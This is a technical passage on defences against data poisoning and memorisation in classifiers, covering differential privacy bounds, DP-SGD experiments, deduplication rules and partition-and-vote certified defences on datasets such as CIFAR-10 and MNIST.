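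### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a property of a training algorithm. An algorithm has it, with parameters ε and δ, if the following holds for any two training sets that differ by one record and any set S of possible models:

P(training on one set gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on the other gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means that one record can have less effect on the trained model. The term δ is a small allowance for rare failures, which is zero in the calculation below. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds when the training set is poisoned, because the definition covers every training set.

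The definition limits the memorisation score in three steps.

1. Let S be the models that give the target its correct label. The training sets of in-models and out-models differ by one record, so p_in ≤ e^ε × p_out.
2. Now let S be the models that give any other label. Then 1 − p_out ≤ e^ε × (1 − p_in).
3. Adding the two inequalities and writing s for the score p_in − p_out gives 1 + s ≤ e^ε × (1 − s). The score is therefore at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

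This limit does not depend on the number of poisons, because in-models and out-models train on the same poisons. Misclassification gain, however, compares a training set with k poisons to one with none. The two sets differ by k records, and each one-record change multiplies the allowed ratio by e^ε, so the limit on the gain is the same formula with kε in place of ε.

| ε | Highest possible memorisation score, with any number of poisons | Highest possible misclassification gain, 4 poisons | Highest possible misclassification gain, 16 poisons |
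|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. At ε = 0.5, it ensures that no set of poisons can raise an ordinary target's score from zero to the 0.25 threshold, but 16 poisons might still force a wrong label almost every time.

A measured score clearly above the limit would suggest a mistake in the training code or in the calculation of ε. It would not be evidence against the explanation, because the limit holds whatever the poisons do. Testing the explanation therefore requires values of ε at which the guarantee still allows a large gain.

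### Private training in practice

DP-SGD, the usual way to train a network with differential privacy, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Liu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks this way and measured membership advantage on their 24 most exposed targets, without any mislabelled copies.

| Training | Test accuracy | Membership advantage |
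|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.55 |
| Ordinary, with the private networks' type of normalisation layer | 80% | 0.37 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 64 | 68% | 0.31 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 16 | 62% | 0.23 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 57% | 0.21 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 51% | 0.24 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 30% | 0.27 |

About half of the fall in advantage at ε = 8 came with the change in the network and its training setup, before any clipping or noise. The lowest advantages are hard to interpret because each setting had only 24 networks and the measure ignores the direction of each target's result, so chance alone could produce an average of about 0.2. The accuracy figures may be lower than they need to be, since a published recipe reaches about 81% at ε = 8 with much longer training.

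An experimenter could test the explanation by adding mislabelled copies to such a comparison at ε = 8. Networks with only 57% accuracy may fail to learn the target for reasons unrelated to privacy, so the comparison also needs non-private networks of the same type, with training stopped early at the same accuracy. If the memorisation gain were as large in the private networks as in the early-stopped networks, that would be evidence against the explanation.

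*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* used DP-SGD to defend against targeted misclassification, with settings too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. The adversary made clean-label poisons by feature collision and added them when the victim retrained an already trained network. An attack on one of the 100 targets counted as a success if any one of many candidate poisons, on its own, changed the target's predicted label at any point during retraining.

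On CIFAR-10, clipping alone reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its original accuracy. Clipping combined with noise achieved the same reduction with a 15% loss. For one target on Purchase-100, the table of shopping records, the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as those of clean examples in a run where the attack succeeded. With DP-SGD, the ratio was 1.1 and the attack failed.

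Clipping was much less effective against an adversary who could use several poisons. On Purchase-100, a simple linear classifier still gave the wrong label for more than 94% of targets at every clipping level, although the average number of poisons needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43. Clipping shortens each poison's gradient, but several short gradients in the same direction still add up. Adding strong noise cut the attack's success rate to 7%, but the classifier lost three quarters of its accuracy.

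An adversary can make up for clipping by adding more poisons, but the target's own record still appears only once. Clipping should therefore reduce memorisation gain more reliably than it prevents misclassification. If clipping stopped mislabelled copies from changing the label that out-models predict for the target but left the memorisation gain intact, that would be evidence against the explanation, which attributes the gain to the target's record overcoming the poisons' effect.

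### Correctly labelled near-copies

Making a record redundant also limits its influence. When Liu and colleagues added correctly labelled near-duplicates of targets that already had eight mislabelled copies, the membership advantage fell from 0.79 to 0.21, which is 0.34 below the level without poisons.

Kernel regression predicts the same order. In the worked example, adding eight correct copies to the eight mislabelled ones reduces the record's effect on the output from 0.21 to 0.06, just below the 0.08 without poisons. An adversary could respond with a ninth mislabelled copy. Including the record would then change the predicted label again, but would move the output only from −0.05 to 0.01, and variation between random seeds would hide most of this change.

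The explanation would have failed this test if the advantage had stayed near 0.79. The result concerns only detection, so label counts could still contradict the explanation. With equal numbers of correct and mislabelled copies, kernel regression gives an output close to zero, so real networks might often mislabel the target whether or not they had trained on its record.

Using near-duplicates as a defence barely reduces accuracy, but it protects only the chosen records, and without a guarantee. It also hides only the exact record, because it was still clear from the networks that something like the target had been in the training data, with an advantage of 0.60.

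### Deduplication

Whether deduplication removes mislabelled copies depends on what it compares. Suppose the adversary adds eight exact copies of a target, all with the same wrong label.

| Rule | What remains for in-models | What remains for out-models |
|---|---|---|
| Delete repeats that have the same image and the same label | The target's record and one mislabelled copy | One mislabelled copy |
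| Keep one version of each image, chosen at random | The target's record one time in nine, otherwise a mislabelled copy | One mislabelled copy |
| Delete every version of an image that appears with conflicting labels | Nothing | All eight mislabelled copies |

The first rule, deduplication, reduces the dose from eight copies to one. Kernel regression predicts that one copy is the most effective dose for a target with few similar neighbours, so deduplication could increase the memorisation gain for such targets. If the gain is small at eight copies and does not rise for these targets after deduplication, the prediction is wrong.

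Under the second rule, the network usually trains on the wrong label alone, so the adversary achieves targeted misclassification.

The third rule has the worst result, although it looks safest. If the target's record is present, its label conflicts with the labels of the eight copies, and the filter deletes all nine. The in-models then behave like clean networks that never saw the target, and usually label an ordinary picture correctly. If the record is absent, nothing conflicts, so the filter keeps the eight copies and they make the out-models wrong. The memorisation score would be close to 1, although no in-model trained on the record. An experimenter should therefore run any deduplication before adding targets and poisons.

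Slightly altered copies can escape all three rules. In 40,000 news passages, Liu and colleagues found 1,726 groups of near-duplicates with a wording overlap of at least 0.5, but only 921 at 0.8, a standard threshold for deletion. On images, altering the copies makes the attack less effective, since Tramèr and colleagues found that altered copies exposed fewer members than exact ones.

### Training on separate parts and voting

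The partition-and-vote defence behind the lethal dose conjecture sets the strictest limit, since an added record can change at most one network's vote. Levine and Feizi (2020) used this property in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to derive a guarantee for each input.

Suppose eight of eleven networks label a picture "ship" and three label it "cat". Two poisoned records can at worst change the vote to six against five, so the answer stays "ship", but a third could reverse it. The certificate for this picture is therefore two, meaning that no two added records of any kind can change the answer. In general, the certificate is half the gap in votes between the two leading labels, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an existing image counts as two changes because it removes one record and adds another.

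The target's own record also counts as one addition. If a target has a certificate of at least k + 1 when its record is left out, adding k poisons, the record, or both cannot change its label. Its memorisation score is then zero with or without the poisons. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of CIFAR-10 test images against nine added records, so eight poisons could not increase memorisation of comparable targets. The corresponding figures were 20 changes for traffic signs and more than 500 for MNIST's handwritten digits.

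The method assigns each image to a partition using the sum of its pixel values and ignores its label, so a mislabelled exact copy of the target goes to the same partition as the target's record. Sixteen such copies can therefore change only one vote. An adversary would have to alter the copies slightly to spread them over other partitions.

Partitioning the data lowers accuracy because each network trains on only a small part of it. With 50 partitions, a CIFAR-10 network trains on about 1,000 images. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that 100 partitions reduced accuracy to just over 20% on a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations. Letting the models label extra data for one another generally restored it to between 70% and 80%.

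Wang and colleagues improved the augmentation of the networks' training images. On CIFAR-10, this let the networks reach the same accuracy with half as much data, which allowed twice as many partitions and roughly doubled the number of poisons the vote could withstand.

Other papers have improved the vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several networks. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every network chooses between the two leading labels. In its example with seven networks, one poisoned record can reverse a plain vote, but reversing the run-off takes at least two. On CIFAR-10, the second round increased the share of images certified against a given number of poisoned records by up to 4.7 percentage points.

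*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes partitioning and voting as still the leading certified defence against general poisoning. The paper's method covers only attackers who change the labels of existing records. Older certificates assume that one changed label can always reverse a network's vote. The new method calculates how many changed labels each vote can withstand, using the equivalence between very wide networks and kernel methods.

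With 10 partitions of CIFAR-10, they certified half of the correctly classified images against 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 partitions. With a single unpartitioned model, some images remained certified up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set. The 219 figure comes from kernel regression with a large ridge penalty, which itself limits each record's weight. None of these numbers applies to adding mislabelled copies of the target.

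Two other recent approaches have different drawbacks. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) trains 1,000 networks on random samples of CIFAR-10 and can add noise to the images, which lowers accuracy when the data isn't poisoned. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies MNIST classifiers against changed labels in a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours for partitioning, but its guarantees are looser when there are many classes.

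A certificate is a theorem, so no result within its range can count against the explanation, but experiments on the individual networks that vote still can. An experimenter could put a few mislabelled copies in the same partition as the target's record and count how often that partition's network gives the correct label with and without the record. If no number of copies makes the network's answer depend more on the record, the explanation fails for training sets of that size. The test requires targets that such a network labels correctly without their records, because with only 1,000 training images many targets will have high memorisation scores before any poisoning.
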